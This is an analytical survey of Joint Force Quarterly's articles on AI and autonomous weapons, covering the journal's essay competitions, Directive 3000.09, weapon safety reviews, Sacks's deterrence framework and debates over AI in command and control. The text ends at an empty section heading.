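# Artificial intelligence and autonomy in Joint Force Quarterly

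## The journal and its articles on AI

*Joint Force Quarterly* (JFQ) is a journal of military and security studies. National Defense University (NDU) Press in Washington publishes it for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking US military officer. It covers the joint force, meaning the US armed services operating together under one commander, for readers in those services, other government departments and US allies. The first issue appeared in 1993, when Colin Powell was Chairman. Since at least 2017, JFQ has published articles on artificial intelligence (AI) and on weapons that can act without a person at the controls. The writers include officers on a year's study leave, Pentagon analysts, a few academics and one sitting Chairman.

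According to the July 2026 issue of NDU Press' *Joint Force Quarterly* (JFQ), every published article has gone through peer review and been cleared for release by the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review. NDU Press also states in a disclaimer that the opinions belong to the contributors and do not necessarily reflect those of the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. An article in JFQ is therefore not a statement of policy, even though the country's top military officer publishes the journal.

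The journal does not appear especially selective. William Eliason, editor in chief from 2010 to 2026, said it received nearly 2,000 submissions in that time, across 60 issues. Recent issues hold 11 to 13 full articles each, and at that rate 60 issues would hold roughly 700, a bit more than a third of the submissions. This estimate is rough because earlier issues may have been larger and the journal probably invited the articles by generals.

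An earlier editor, David Gurney, told authors in *Welcome to Joint Force Quarterly* (2009) to concentrate on the question "so what?", to write about campaigns and strategy more than single engagements, and to leave out jargon. This advice favors people who know how a headquarters works and have something to recommend. The journal cannot publish classified material, so an officer who has watched an AI targeting system fail in a secret trial cannot write about it there, and authors are likely to rely on doctrine, history and public reporting more often than measurements. Authors do disagree with the Pentagon, but they are unlikely to argue in the Chairman's own journal that the United States should not build a given weapon at all.

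### Terms

Artificial intelligence is a loose name for computer systems that do work that would otherwise require human perception or judgment, such as spotting a vehicle in a photograph or drafting a summary. Most of what now goes by the name is machine learning, in which a computer works out a model from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In the July 2026 issue, Emily Goldman, a cyber strategist at the National Security Agency, and Robert Grossman, who directs a data science center at the University of Chicago, break the process into steps. Someone collects data and uses it to estimate the model (training), the model turns new inputs into outputs (inference), and someone builds the model into a useful system (deployment). Their example is a classifier that gives an image one of four labels: jeep, truck, tank, or none of these. A large language model is also this kind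 of model, built from a very large amount of text. Goldman and Grossman use the term "agentic AI" for systems that pursue goals and make decisions without human input, and adapt as circumstances change.

Automation, the older idea, means that a machine carries out steps someone fixed in advance, as a simple autopilot holds a heading. Autonomy is a system's ability to perform given functions without human intervention. It applies to particular functions rather than whole machines, and it comes in degrees, so there is no sharp line between the two ideas. For example, Goldman and Grossman describe Ukrainian drones that are autonomous only in the last stretch of flight. A person chooses the target, flies the drone toward it by radio, and hands control to a computer vision model before the drone comes within range of Russian jamming. The model then locks onto the pixels that show the target and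 steers the drone into it.

Military writers often describe people's role in such work by how close they are to "the loop". Goldman and Grossman use "in the loop" for a person who is part of the process, "on the loop" for one who supervises it, and "near the loop" for one who can intervene under certain conditions.

A commander directs forces through command and control (C2), which includes the authority to give orders, the staff who prepare them and the networks that carry them. AI tools can be used in C2 without involving weapons, for instance to sort intelligence reports before a commander sees them.

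### The student essay competitions

Some of JFQ's AI articles began as coursework. Joint professional military education (JPME) is the system of war and staff colleges that prepares officers to work across the services, and NDU Press has run essay competitions for JPME students for decades. NDU Press's *Essay Rules* for 2024–25 set out three categories: research essays of up to 8,000 words in the Secretary of Defense's competition, and research essays of up to 5,000 words and strategy articles of up to 1,500 words in the Chairman's. Foreign students at the eligible schools may also enter.

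Students can enter only through their schools, which hold internal contests and nominate the best essays. Nobody may edit an essay after it is nominated. Faculty from the participating schools judge in two rounds, first online and then over two days at NDU's headquarters at Fort McNair. A code replaces the author's name, and judges do not read papers from their own schools. They score essays for innovation, feasibility, clarity and persuasiveness, and the highest average across both rounds wins. JFQ prints the first-place essays in its fourth-quarter issue.

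The AI entries that placed have mostly been about how to use the technology, which fits the judges' practice of scoring for feasibility. NDU Press recorded that Lieutenant Colonel Paul Golden of the Army War College took third place among the strategy articles in 2019 with an essay on how the military should buy AI. In 2020, 26 judges from 14 institutions read 72 submissions. NDU Press' *Winners of the 2020 Essay Competitions* (2020) lists Colonel Mark Zais, also of the Army War College, as first in the same category for an essay on AI as a decision-making technology. A joint winner of the Secretary's competition that year wrote about remotely piloted airstrikes, which are a different subject because they have a human pilot.

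Then AI dropped off the lists for two years. Neither the 2021 round, with a record 110 submissions according to NDU Press' *Winners of the 2021 Essay Competition* (2021), nor the 97 entries in NDU Press' *Winners of the 2022 Essay Competitions* (2022) produced a placed essay with AI in its title. It came back in 2023, the first round to finish after the release of ChatGPT. That year 29 judges from 17 institutions chose among 95 submissions, and three of the ten essays that placed were about AI, as NDU Press' *Winners of the 2023 Essay Competitions* (2023) shows:

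- Lieutenant Colonel Benjamin Donham tied for first among the Chairman's research papers with a plan for medical AI across the services.
- Lieutenant Colonel Adam Dykstra came second in that category, writing on AI, social media and disinformation.
- Lieutenant Colonel Jeffrey Wong came third in the Secretary's competition, on what machine learning can and cannot do for commanders in combat.

In 2024, again, no winning essay had AI in its title. NDU Press' *Winners of the 2024 Essay Competitions* (2024) reports 97 submissions, 28 judges and 17 institutions, and the winning essays were about supply lines against China, naval blockade and recruiting. Titles are a crude test, since an essay on the changing character of war may well discuss AI, but they do not suggest that the judges consistently favored the subject.

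Each year the staff of NDU Press give the Maerz Awards to the most influential articles of the previous four issues. Among the winning articles printed from 2018 through 2023, none mentions AI or autonomy in its title. The July 2023 issue had several candidates on these subjects, but from its lead section the staff chose an article on quantum computing.

NDU Press planned a 2025 round, with nominations due in April and final judging in May, but it is unclear whether the round was completed. NDU Press' *Joint Force Quarterly* (2025) lists no winners in the contents of the issue for the fourth quarter of 2025, where they would normally appear. Zais and Donham were both published as winners. For the academic year 2026, however, NDU Press postponed both competitions and suggested that students with a strong essay submit it to JFQ, where a student writing on AI now competes with every other contributor.

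### The articles from 2017 to 2026

The earliest articles in the table below come from three consecutive issues. NDU Press' *Joint Force Quarterly 85* (2017) includes one on defending against small commercial drones. NDU Press' *Joint Force Quarterly 86* (2017) has two on autonomous systems, including *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* by Hall (2017), a Joint Staff analyst. NDU Press' *Joint Force Quarterly 87* (2017) has one on robot swarms. The 2020 entries are an article by Brian Ray, Jeanne Forgey and Benjamin Mathias and the prize essay *Artificial Intelligence* by Zais (2020). The entries for 2021 and July 2023 come from the contents of NDU Press' *Joint Force Quarterly 103* (2021) and NDU Press' *Joint Force Quarterly 110* (2023), and the deepfake exercise comes from NDU Press' online list of postings.

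| Year | Issue | Author and post | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 85 | Anthony Tingle and David Tyree | Defense against small drones |
| 2017 | 86 | Hall, retired Air Force colonel, autonomy analyst on the Joint Staff | Safety of autonomous weapons |
| 2017 | 86 | Andrew Hill and Heath Niemi | Command once fully autonomous weapons arrive |
| 2017 | 87 | Jules Hurst | Robot swarms in the attack |
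| 2020 | 96 | Brian Ray, Jeanne Forgey and Benjamin Mathias | AI and autonomy across the joint force's functions |
| 2020 | 99 | Zais, Army colonel, Army War College student | AI as an aid to decisions |
| 2021 | 103 | John Murray, general heading Army Futures Command, and Richard Hagner | AI and the pace of command in an Army experiment |
| 2021 | 103 | T.X. Hammes, NDU research fellow | Whether new technology favors the defender |
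| 2021 | 103 | Kelly John Ward | Teaching new technologies at the war colleges |
| 2023 | 110 | Mark Milley, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Technology and the changing character of war |
| 2023 | 110 | Steven Sacks | Deterrence with lethal autonomous weapons |
| 2023 | 110 | Iain Cruickshank | A workforce able to use AI |
| 2023 | 110 | Frank Hoffman | Review of two books on AI in war |
| 2023 | 111 | Benjamin Donham, Army lieutenant colonel, Army War College student | Medical AI |
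| 2025 | 118 | *Finding Deepfakes* | A tabletop exercise with a flawed AI detector |
| 2025 | 119 | Michael Silver, Kellen Sick, Matthew Snyder and Justin Farnell | AI and the design of military organizations |
| 2026 | 120 | Emily Goldman, National Security Agency, and Robert Grossman, University of Chicago | Advantage from data and models |
| 2026 | 120 | Andrew Hall and four colleagues | AI in supplying blood to the field |

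The table has large gaps. Issues 56 to 84 (2010 to early 2017), 90 to 98 (apart from the one article in issue 96), 100 to 102, 104 to 109 and 112 to 116 were not checked, and issues 85, 88, 89, 99 and 117 were only partly checked. The lack of entries before 2017 is therefore not evidence that JFQ ignored the subject in those years, and there may be few entries between 2018 and 2022 only because the sample includes so few issues from that period.

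Complete contents are available for three issues. In issue 110, from July 2023, three of the 13 full articles deal with AI or autonomy, counting Milley's, which also covers much else. One of the issue's four book reviews does too. Issue 119, from late 2025, has one such article out of 11, and issue 120 has two out of 12. Issue 86, from 2017, also had two. Four issues are too few to show a trend, but they don't suggest that AI is taking over the journal. Most of what JFQ prints is still about other subjects, such as logistics, the Arctic, medicine, deterrence, and the education of officers.

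### The editor's remarks, and a thin 2026

"None of us can stop talking about AI," the editor, Eliason, wrote in the summary that opens issue 119, reproduced in NDU Press' *Joint Force Quarterly 119* (2026). He was introducing the only article on AI in the issue. The remark may be a fair description of discussion at the Pentagon, if not of the issue's contents.

Eliason (2023) had said more two years before, in *Executive Summary* for issue 111, published in October 2023. It discussed the warnings of Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who were then giving talks about the book on AI they had written with Daniel Huttenlocher of MIT. Kissinger wanted governments and industry to agree on limits soon. Eliason compared this with earlier attempts to restrain dangerous machines, from the naval conference of 1921–22 to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation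 Treaty. Schmidt thought that an attacker with enough AI would beat the defender. Eliason sounded doubtful about this, and asked whether war could become so simple that better analysis would decide it. The editor also wondered whether the United States was entering an AI arms race or had already been in one for years, and left the question to contributors.

In his summary for issue 119, Eliason announced that JFQ would print far fewer copies from the next issue on because of tight budgets and the shift to digital reading. The few remaining copies go mainly to the JPME schools, the Joint Staff and the staffs of the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function. Other readers can buy a copy from the government bookstore or read the journal online. Eliason also noted the retirement of Jeffrey Smotherman, the executive editor, who had worked on 84 of the 119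 issues.

Eliason expected issue 120 "after the New Year", but NDU Press did not post its first pieces until September 8, 2026, under a July date. It had posted the articles of issue 119 between December 22, 2025 and January 9, 2026, and no others in the months between. The issue numbers are consecutive, so the quarterly had no issue for the first two quarters of 2026. Issue 120 was Eliason's last after nearly 16 years as editor. In early December, NDU Press' *Joint Force Quarterly* (2026) still listed it as the current issue.

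## Autonomous weapons: safety and deterrence

### Drones and robots before 2017

JFQ was publishing articles on unmanned weapons well before its 2017 pieces on autonomy. In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2010), Amitai Etzioni, a professor at George Washington University, defended strikes by remotely piloted drones. He blamed bystander deaths mainly on fighters who pose as civilians, and wanted a new Geneva convention under which such fighters would lose most of their civilian rights. He answered critics worried about accountability by saying that when intelligence was weaker or more bystanders were present, more people of higher rank reviewed a strike beforehand. Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, soon published a rebuttal, *The Flimsy Case for Drone Warfare* (2010).

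Etzioni expected the next weapon to raise "similar issues", but an autonomous weapon raises at least one new issue because it can pick a target after the officers have finished their review.

JFQ took up weapons of this kind two years later in *No One at the Controls* (Thurnher 2012), which argued that the law of armed conflict would allow them in most circumstances. Jeffrey Thurnher, an Army lawyer teaching at the Naval War College, went through four legal tests. An attack must serve a military purpose, distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage expected, and avoid unnecessary suffering. Thurnher thought a list of valid targets would ensure that attacks served a military purpose, and ordinary ammunition would avoid unnecessary suffering. Telling fighters from civilians is harder when the enemy wears no uniform, but a robot can hold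 its fire until someone shoots at it because it has no life to protect.

The test for excessive harm is the difficult one because it depends on what a reasonable commander would judge. Thurnher proposed that the commander set a maximum number of expected civilian casualties, above which the robot would need human approval. But the commander sets that number before the mission, and the value of a target can change during it. Expected casualties that are proportionate when a missile launcher is about to fire may be excessive after it has fired.

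Thurnher also advised commanders to use the robots where there are few civilians, such as underwater or in Korea's demilitarized zone, to avoid using them against insurgents, and to make sure they could recall them at once. But a commander cannot recall a robot that is out of contact, and one of Thurnher's main reasons for wanting the robots was that they can keep fighting after an enemy has cut their communications. Human Rights Watch rejected such weapons altogether, arguing that they could not meet legal standards and would also weaken non-legal safeguards. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) set out to answer this view in *Out of the Loop*.

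By 2016, the concern was adversaries' robots. Hammes (2016), in *Cheap Technology Will Challenge U.S. Tactical Dominance*, pointed out that targeting is easier for insurgents than for the United States, since a group with no aircraft of its own can send a drone to attack any parked aircraft it finds. A three-ounce warhead would be enough to destroy the aircraft. Hammes estimated that a factory with 100 3D printers, using much faster printing methods then in development, could make 10,000 drones a day, although assembly and shipping would then limit output. For the price of one Virginia-class submarine, a country could buy 17,500 long-range underwater drones.

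Hammes thought autonomy made these numbers dangerous, because a drone that finds its own target needs no pilot and has no radio link for an enemy to jam. Ukraine's drones with computer vision have since supported his point about jamming.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. When such a weapon is lethal, military writers call it a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS). The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

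Developers must also show through realistic testing that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding. Some types are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in urgent cases.

The January 2023 revision kept the rule on human judgment, added the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, and created a working group to advise the senior reviewers. It also extended the exemptions from senior review to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people.

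Most of this controls what the department builds and fields. The directive has little on use in combat beyond a duty to take care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary, tried to fill the gap with CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Nearly five years later, the U.S. Army War College's *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026) still called for "unambiguous employment criteria" in its abstract. The criticism seems fair, because rules of engagement can supply the detail for a particular operation but do not give commanders a common standard for deciding, say, whether a weapon suited to open sea may go into a crowded strait. Thurnher's advice on where to send the robots was an early attempt at such a standard.

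### Hall's safety review

Hall, a Joint Staff analyst, wrote in 2017 under the 2012 version of the directive and thought the existing safeguards were sound. Hall treated autonomy as a capability that lets the whole human-machine system carry out a mission "with or without human intervention". The article's scale, from tightly to loosely coupled systems, comes from a 2015 Pentagon technical assessment. In a tightly coupled system, the machine feeds information to a person, for example by alerting a soldier to a threat. A loosely coupled system works with less human input, like a strike aircraft that has lost contact with its base. The coupling can change during a mission as contact is lost and restored.

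Hall acknowledged that more complex software has more ways to fail, and that an enemy may hack a weapon to disable it or turn it against its owner. Spoofing, or feeding false signals to the sensors, works better on machines than on people because machines lack the common sense to notice that the data look wrong. Jamming can leave a weapon without enough information to act on its own or report back.

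The safeguard is a review that begins before anyone builds the weapon. Hall described it as part of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the process through which the Pentagon decided what new equipment the joint force needed:

1. The organization that wants the weapon identifies which functions need autonomy, and decides whether the benefit justifies the risk. Officials check the planned use against policy and law.
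2. The weapon goes to a joint safety review if any service could use it in joint operations. This rule comes from a 2005 memorandum of the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which advises the Chairman on what the forces need. The review covers storage, handling and transport as well as use.
3. The sponsor writes the safety features into a Capability Development Document, with measurable targets that testers can check later.
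4. Reviewers issue a Weapon Safety Endorsement, and the program can move into engineering and manufacturing development.

Safety work then continues for as long as the weapon is in service. If the weapon misses a safety target, the department can withdraw its approval of the requirement or change the program.

The endorsement comes too early to show much about how a finished weapon behaves. Slides from around 2005 by the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity, a Navy office, describe it as confirming that the requirements documents adequately address weapon safety. This early review is useful because designers who have to list hazards at the start can still design around them, but the endorsement is not evidence that the weapon will choose the right target.

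Hall's measurable targets don't supply that evidence either. The article says three should be mandatory: one for protecting personnel from hostile action, one for the weapon's own survival, and one for whether it fits into military networks. Its sample figures are about speed, such as passing on target data within 10 seconds. None of these measures how often the weapon attacks something it shouldn't, which is surely the first thing a safety reviewer would want to know.

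Hall conceded that operators find it increasingly hard to predict how a system will perform against an adversary who adapts, and recommended more simulation, experiments and testing. These help up to a point. If a weapon completes 300 independent trials without a wrongful attack, testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 1 percent, but only in conditions like those of the trials. An enemy will look for conditions the testers left out. A review before fielding therefore can't assure the weapon's behavior in general, but it can more plausibly assure limits on the damage, such as a fixed area, a time after which the weapon shuts down, and a short list of target types. The article would be stronger if Hall had recommended such limits.

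### The end of JCIDS

The process in Hall's article no longer exists. In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered an end to JCIDS, which critics considered slow, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025). The order, the Department of Defense's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, gave every part of the department a "simple test" of whether it was speeding up delivery. One service official asked Breaking Defense whether the Pentagon would now move faster "in the right direction".

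The replacement took effect on January 15, 2026. Under the new rules, summarized in the slides *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, each service approves its own requirements. The oversight council steps in only on joint matters. It reviews whether systems work together, whether they duplicate each other and whether they help with a ranked list of joint problems, but not whether they are safe. The services now handle the certifications that JCIDS had "mandated", probably including the Weapon Safety Endorsement, though the slides do not name it.

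The joint safety review is more likely to have survived, because it also has a basis outside JCIDS. The Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014), a manual last amended in 2018, rests on the department's acquisition rules. AcqNotes' *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Process*, a reference page for acquisition staff, explains that the review covers joint weapons that never went through JCIDS, including those for urgent needs, and that a change affecting safety can trigger a new review. That could matter if developers retrain a weapon's software after it is fielded. The senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 do not depend on JCIDS either.

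Still, the check is probably weaker than the one Hall praised. The manual applies to weapons that two or more parts of the department intend to use, whereas the 2005 memorandum covered anything a service *could* use in joint operations. A drone that only the Army plans to buy may now face only the Army's own safety board. Time pressure is also greater. For urgent needs in an ongoing conflict, the new process sets limits of 15 days to approve the requirement and a year to field the first weapons. It also allows compromises in training to save time, which can leave operators less likely to notice that an autonomous weapon is going wrong.

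### Sacks on deterrence

Hall was mainly concerned with preventing a weapon from firing by mistake. Later JFQ authors paid more attention to how an enemy would respond. In *Countering Swarms* (2022), Jonathan Bell, an Army colonel, warned that an unexpected decision by a drone swarm could provoke a counterattack or a diplomatic crisis, though he spent most of the article on defending US bases. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (2023), Steven Sacks, a Marine Corps Reserve captain and security adviser, tried to work out when autonomous weapons would prevent a war and when they might start one. He had in mind a confrontation between the United States and China over a US ally in the Pacific.

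The argument begins with the claim that a government that risks machines instead of people faces less opposition at home, so it may be readier to escalate. This is plausible, but a government that loses a machine instead of people can also have less reason to retaliate. When Iran shot down an unmanned US aircraft in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone.

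Robot boats may also be a weaker deterrent than troops, a point Sacks comes close to but does not draw out. The article recalls the US brigade sent to West Berlin in 1961 to serve as a "plate-glass window" that the Soviets could not break without bringing in the United States. This worked because attacking the brigade would have meant killing American soldiers. An attacker who sinks a few robot boats has killed nobody, and may reasonably doubt that Washington will go to war over them.

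Sacks's second premise is that software adds uncertainty. Engineers often cannot trace why a neural network made a decision, combat differs from the training data, and an enemy may tamper with the code. Sacks cites a 2020 RAND wargame in which autonomous systems were worse than people at understanding signals. The article's other example, Chinese chatbots that began criticizing the Communist Party in 2017, is weak evidence about weapons.

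The third premise is that deterrence depends on two things, whether the weapon is predictably lethal and whether the enemy knows it. Sacks applies this to a naval blockade of autonomous vessels programmed to attack any foreign craft that comes within a set distance. An aggressor approaches in crewed ships, and the defender announces that the blockade is in autonomous mode. There are four possible cases:

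| | Enemy has received the signal | Enemy has not |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapon is predictable** | Tripwire deterrence | Single-side uncertainty |
| **Weapon is not predictable** | Tripwire bluff | Brinkmanship deterrence |

In tripwire deterrence, both sides know where the line is and what will happen if the aggressor crosses it. Sacks considers this the most stable case. A tripwire bluff looks the same to the aggressor, but the defender's autonomous vessels are untested or have given inconsistent results, so the bluff lasts only until the aggressor becomes suspicious and probes the line. In single-side uncertainty, the vessels work, but the defender has kept the tests secret, so the aggressor has to guess. In brinkmanship deterrence, neither side knows what the vessels will do. Sacks thinks better training data can move a country from brinkmanship to single-side uncertainty, and open testing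 can then move it to tripwire deterrence. Sacks therefore recommends letting the enemy see more of the testing.

A simple calculation, which Sacks doesn't use, helps to test this. Let G be what the aggressor gains by getting through, L what it loses if the blockade fires, and p the probability it assigns to the blockade firing. Crossing is a bad bet if p is greater than G / (G + L). If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold is only 20 percent. A blockade can therefore deter even if the aggressor thinks it probably won't fire, which supports Sacks's suggestion that unpredictability may be a deterrent in itself.

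But a weapon that may fail to fire at a ship inside the line may also fire at one outside it. If the aggressor sees a 10 percent chance of suffering the same loss even when it stays back, staying back becomes less attractive and the threshold for p rises to 28 percent. Unpredictability therefore deters only while the aggressor believes that restraint will keep it safe. Sacks also prefers to use surprise differently, by unveiling a new weapon at an exercise so that China suspects there are better ones in reserve.

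The larger difficulty is proving that the blockade is in autonomous mode. Sacks suggests that openly switching a weapon to autonomous operation can show determination, but does not explain how the enemy would check that the switch had been made. Because the mode is a software setting, a test can show that the vessels are able to fire on their own, but not that they are currently set to do so. The defender could remove the crews, which satellites might observe, but operators ashore could still be in control through a link the enemy hasn't found. Publishing the code would make the claim easier to check, but would also help the enemy hack the vessels. Most real blockades would therefore probably fall under single-side uncertainty, however open the testing had been.

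An aggressor that knows where the line is can also test it without risking a crew. The aggressor in Sacks's example sends crewed ships, but it could first send empty boats to see which vessels fire and make them use up their ammunition. If the rule really is to attack any foreign craft, the first victim might be a neutral freighter.

Sacks disagrees with Hall because they define autonomy differently. Both describe a spectrum, but Hall's measures how people and machines share a task, while Sacks's measures how far the machine can operate without people. Sacks also writes that better training makes a system more autonomous. This confuses autonomy with competence, because the untested vessels in the tripwire bluff are just as autonomous as the reliable ones but worse at the job.

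Hall wanted the use of autonomous weapons to stay "clearly in the hands of human control", and Thurnher wanted a way to shut them down at any moment. Such safeguards would make Sacks's tripwire a less believable threat, because an aggressor who knows about an off switch can hope that the defender will lose its nerve and use it.

Sacks mentions Directive 3000.09 only briefly, as a 2012 order that humans keep appropriate oversight of the use of force. He does not discuss the revision published five months before the article. His endnote dates the directive to January 25, 2012, which combines the day of the revised version with the year of the original. Both versions require a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its commander intended to break off or ask an operator for input. Designers of an autonomous blockade would have to build in that exception, and an aggressor could try to exploit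 it.

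## AI in command and the speed of decisions

Most of JFQ's articles on AI in command and control claim that AI shortens the time from sensing something to acting on it, and that the faster side wins. John Boyd, an Air Force fighter pilot, held this view about speed before the software existed. He described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop), and thought the side that went through it faster would gain the advantage. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the advantage as going to whoever does this "more skillfully and rapidly", but JFQ's articles cover speed much more than skill.

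"Faster" can mean three things. A computer can process data sooner, for instance by sorting drone footage that would take analysts a week to sort. A commander can reach a decision sooner. Or a machine can make the decision itself, with nobody reviewing it first. Authors often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for the others.

An officer who wants only faster data processing may still come under pressure to delegate the decision. Suppose a headquarters takes 60 minutes from first sighting to attack: 40 to process the data, 10 for the commander to decide and 10 to carry out the order. Software that processes data ten times as fast cuts the total to 24 minutes. Another tenfold increase in speed saves less than four more minutes, because the commander and the crews still need 20. The commander now accounts for about half the delay, so the obvious way to go faster is to remove the commander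 from the process.

### Predictions for the seven joint functions

In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems Across the Seven Joint Functions* (2020), Ray, Forgey and Mathias made the broadest set of predictions. The authors, two Army Reserve colonels and an Air National Guard pilot, covered the seven groups of activities that US doctrine uses to organize operations: command and control, intelligence, fires (attacks on targets, mostly with weapons), movement and maneuver, protection, sustainment, and information. They wanted joint headquarters to add a cell of specialists in AI and autonomous systems.

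In command and control, they expected AI to give commanders a fuller and more current picture of the battlefield and to suggest courses of action. They also thought it could help a commander identify civilians and judge whether a strike was proportionate. Their best example was software that went through more than 90,000 Facebook posts a day by Islamic State and its sympathizers, which no team of people could have done as quickly. That example and another, an aircraft processor that carries out 87 billion instructions a second, show fast processing but not that any commander decided sooner or better.

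They did see a difficulty with going further. A commander who delegates a task sets limits, and a subordinate who comes close to one is supposed to ask for guidance, but a fast machine may act before the commander can respond. It is also unclear who is responsible for an attack that no person ordered.

They expected people to keep directing intelligence work. They thought software could help choose what to collect, although commanders would be slow to accept this, and could easily handle the routine distribution of reports. They had the greatest hopes for processing, such as finding objects in images. They cited ImageNet, an annual contest in which many programs had reached 97.3 percent accuracy, which they considered far better than the average person. But the contest used ordinary photographs, and its best-known score counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the program's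 five best guesses. By that measure, a classifier with only four possible labels (jeep, truck, tank and none of these) would score 100 percent whatever the picture showed.

Even if the 97.3 percent figure is accurate, most of the software's alarms can be false when targets are rare. Suppose analysts have 10,000 images, ten of which show a missile launcher, and the software is right 97.3 percent of the time whether or not there is a launcher. It will find nearly all the launchers but also raise about 270 false alarms, so only one alarm in 29 will be real. The analysts would have only 280 images to check instead of 10,000, but a commander who attacked on the alarms alone would nearly always hit the wrong target.

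For fires, Ray and colleagues quoted Bruce Jette, then the Army's head of acquisition, who gave a good argument for handing some decisions to machines. Jette argued that if an enemy fires a barrage of artillery and a person has to approve each interception, "there are not enough men to put in the loop". This is convincing for shells in flight, which leave only seconds to act and carry nobody, but much less so for targets on the ground. A pause is worth taking if the chance that it reveals a mistake, multiplied by the harm the mistake would do, exceeds the harm caused by the delay. That is usually the case for a building that will still be there in an hour.

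The three authors also doubted that many senior officers would accept the risk of an autonomous weapon that could not weigh civilian harm as a reasonable commander would, the test Thurnher had found difficult in 2012. Programmers could restrict the weapon to situations where it was safe, but there might be too few of those to justify its cost. The authors expected some of the quickest gains in sustainment, where a few minutes hardly matter, for example from software that predicts engine failures.

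### A forecast during the pandemic

The services need networks that work together to act faster on shared data. Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's effort to link all their sensors, headquarters and weapons. In 2020, JFQ issue 99 published *Decision Superiority Through Joint All-Domain Command and Control* by General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who had just retired from the command that defends North America. The paper sets out four steps. Staff find the most authoritative source for each piece of data, put the data in a shared cloud and display it on a common map. In the fourth step, machines predict what will happen next and suggest options, but humans "will still make the decision".

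The article describes a real operation, which is rare in this literature. When the command took charge of military help with COVID-19, its staff spent hundreds of hours compiling spreadsheets and slides that were out of date by the time they were finished. They then gave medical units in New York phones with custom apps so that the units could report directly. On April 14, 2020, a model predicted an outbreak around Stamford, Connecticut, and O'Shaughnessy sent medical teams there in advance. He reports 412 new cases on April 19 and 2,109 on April 22.

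This is decent evidence that better data can help a commander act in time, but weaker evidence that AI can. Much of the time saved came from letting medics report directly instead of through layers of headquarters. The forecast rested on people leaving Manhattan for the Connecticut suburbs, which a person looking at a map might also have predicted, and O'Shaughnessy doesn't say how often the model was wrong. A virus also doesn't try to deceive the people tracking it. O'Shaughnessy hoped that machines would learn to spot an adversary's preparations from signs such as orders for spare parts, but an adversary who knows this can place such orders to mislead them.

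### Milley, and who should decide

In *Strategic Inflection Point*, Milley (2023) was more interested in where decisions should be made. He followed the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz in distinguishing the nature of war from its character. The nature of war, a violent contest of wills for political ends, full of fear and chance, does not change. Its character is how, where and with what weapons people fight, and Milley thought this was changing fundamentally.

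Milley predicted that in the next war, sensors would be everywhere and AI would help interpret their data, so forces would have few places to hide. AI-driven weapons and long-range missiles would make the fastest vehicles seem slow. Units would therefore have to be small, dispersed and constantly moving, and "centralized micromanaged leadership from the top will be ineffective". He wanted mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it.

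The argument from sensors to decentralized command leaves out some steps, but it is reasonable. Large headquarters are easy to find. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) opens with a map of a US brigade's electronic emissions during training, with the command posts in bright red. An enemy with such a map can attack the headquarters or jam its links, and units that are used to waiting for orders will be stuck.

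Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, called the article "gibberish" a few weeks after it came out. Part of his Forever Wars post, *Mark Milley's Last Mistake*, is about Milley's conduct under President Trump and has no bearing on the argument, but his other complaints are relevant. He found the treatment of AI as shallow as a briefing slide. He objected that Milley listed drones, robots, sensors and missiles without ranking them, and that Milley's response to a supposedly historic change was closer cooperation between the services, which the military had been pursuing for at least 40 years. Ackerman also objected that the article ignored climate change.

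Ackerman's complaint about ranking is fair, because an official with a fixed budget could not tell from the article what to buy first. But he also wrote that Milley gave no guidance on what the technology should achieve, and he did not discuss the conclusion about command, which is specific enough that it could be proved wrong.

McGiffin (2024), an Army captain teaching at West Point, argued in *Mission (Command) Complete* that commanders used to delegate because they were too far from the fighting to know what was happening. If JADC2 gives them an almost immediate picture, with AI to analyze it, they have less reason to delegate. Autonomous weapons may also begin to replace subordinate units, "shifting C2 back up the chain of command". McGiffin still thought tactical units would need more freedom than mission command usually allows, and that the headquarters between them and senior commanders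 would become "extraneous and cumbersome".

Whether Milley or McGiffin is right depends mostly on whether communications links survive. McGiffin describes commanders with near-immediate information, while Milley describes troops who must endure "continuous isolation". The war in Ukraine supports Milley's view, because jamming there has been bad enough that drones need to finish their attacks without a radio link. Against an enemy who cannot jam, however, some generals will probably direct platoons from another continent.

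Commanders would find it hard to centralize while the network works and delegate only when it fails, although the Air Force formula that Hecker sets out, "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution", leaves room for this. Mission command depends on competent subordinates and mutual trust, and officers who have spent years asking permission will not suddenly acquire either when the satellites go down. If Milley is right about isolation, commanders should delegate in peacetime even when the network is good enough that they don't have to.

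### Faster planning

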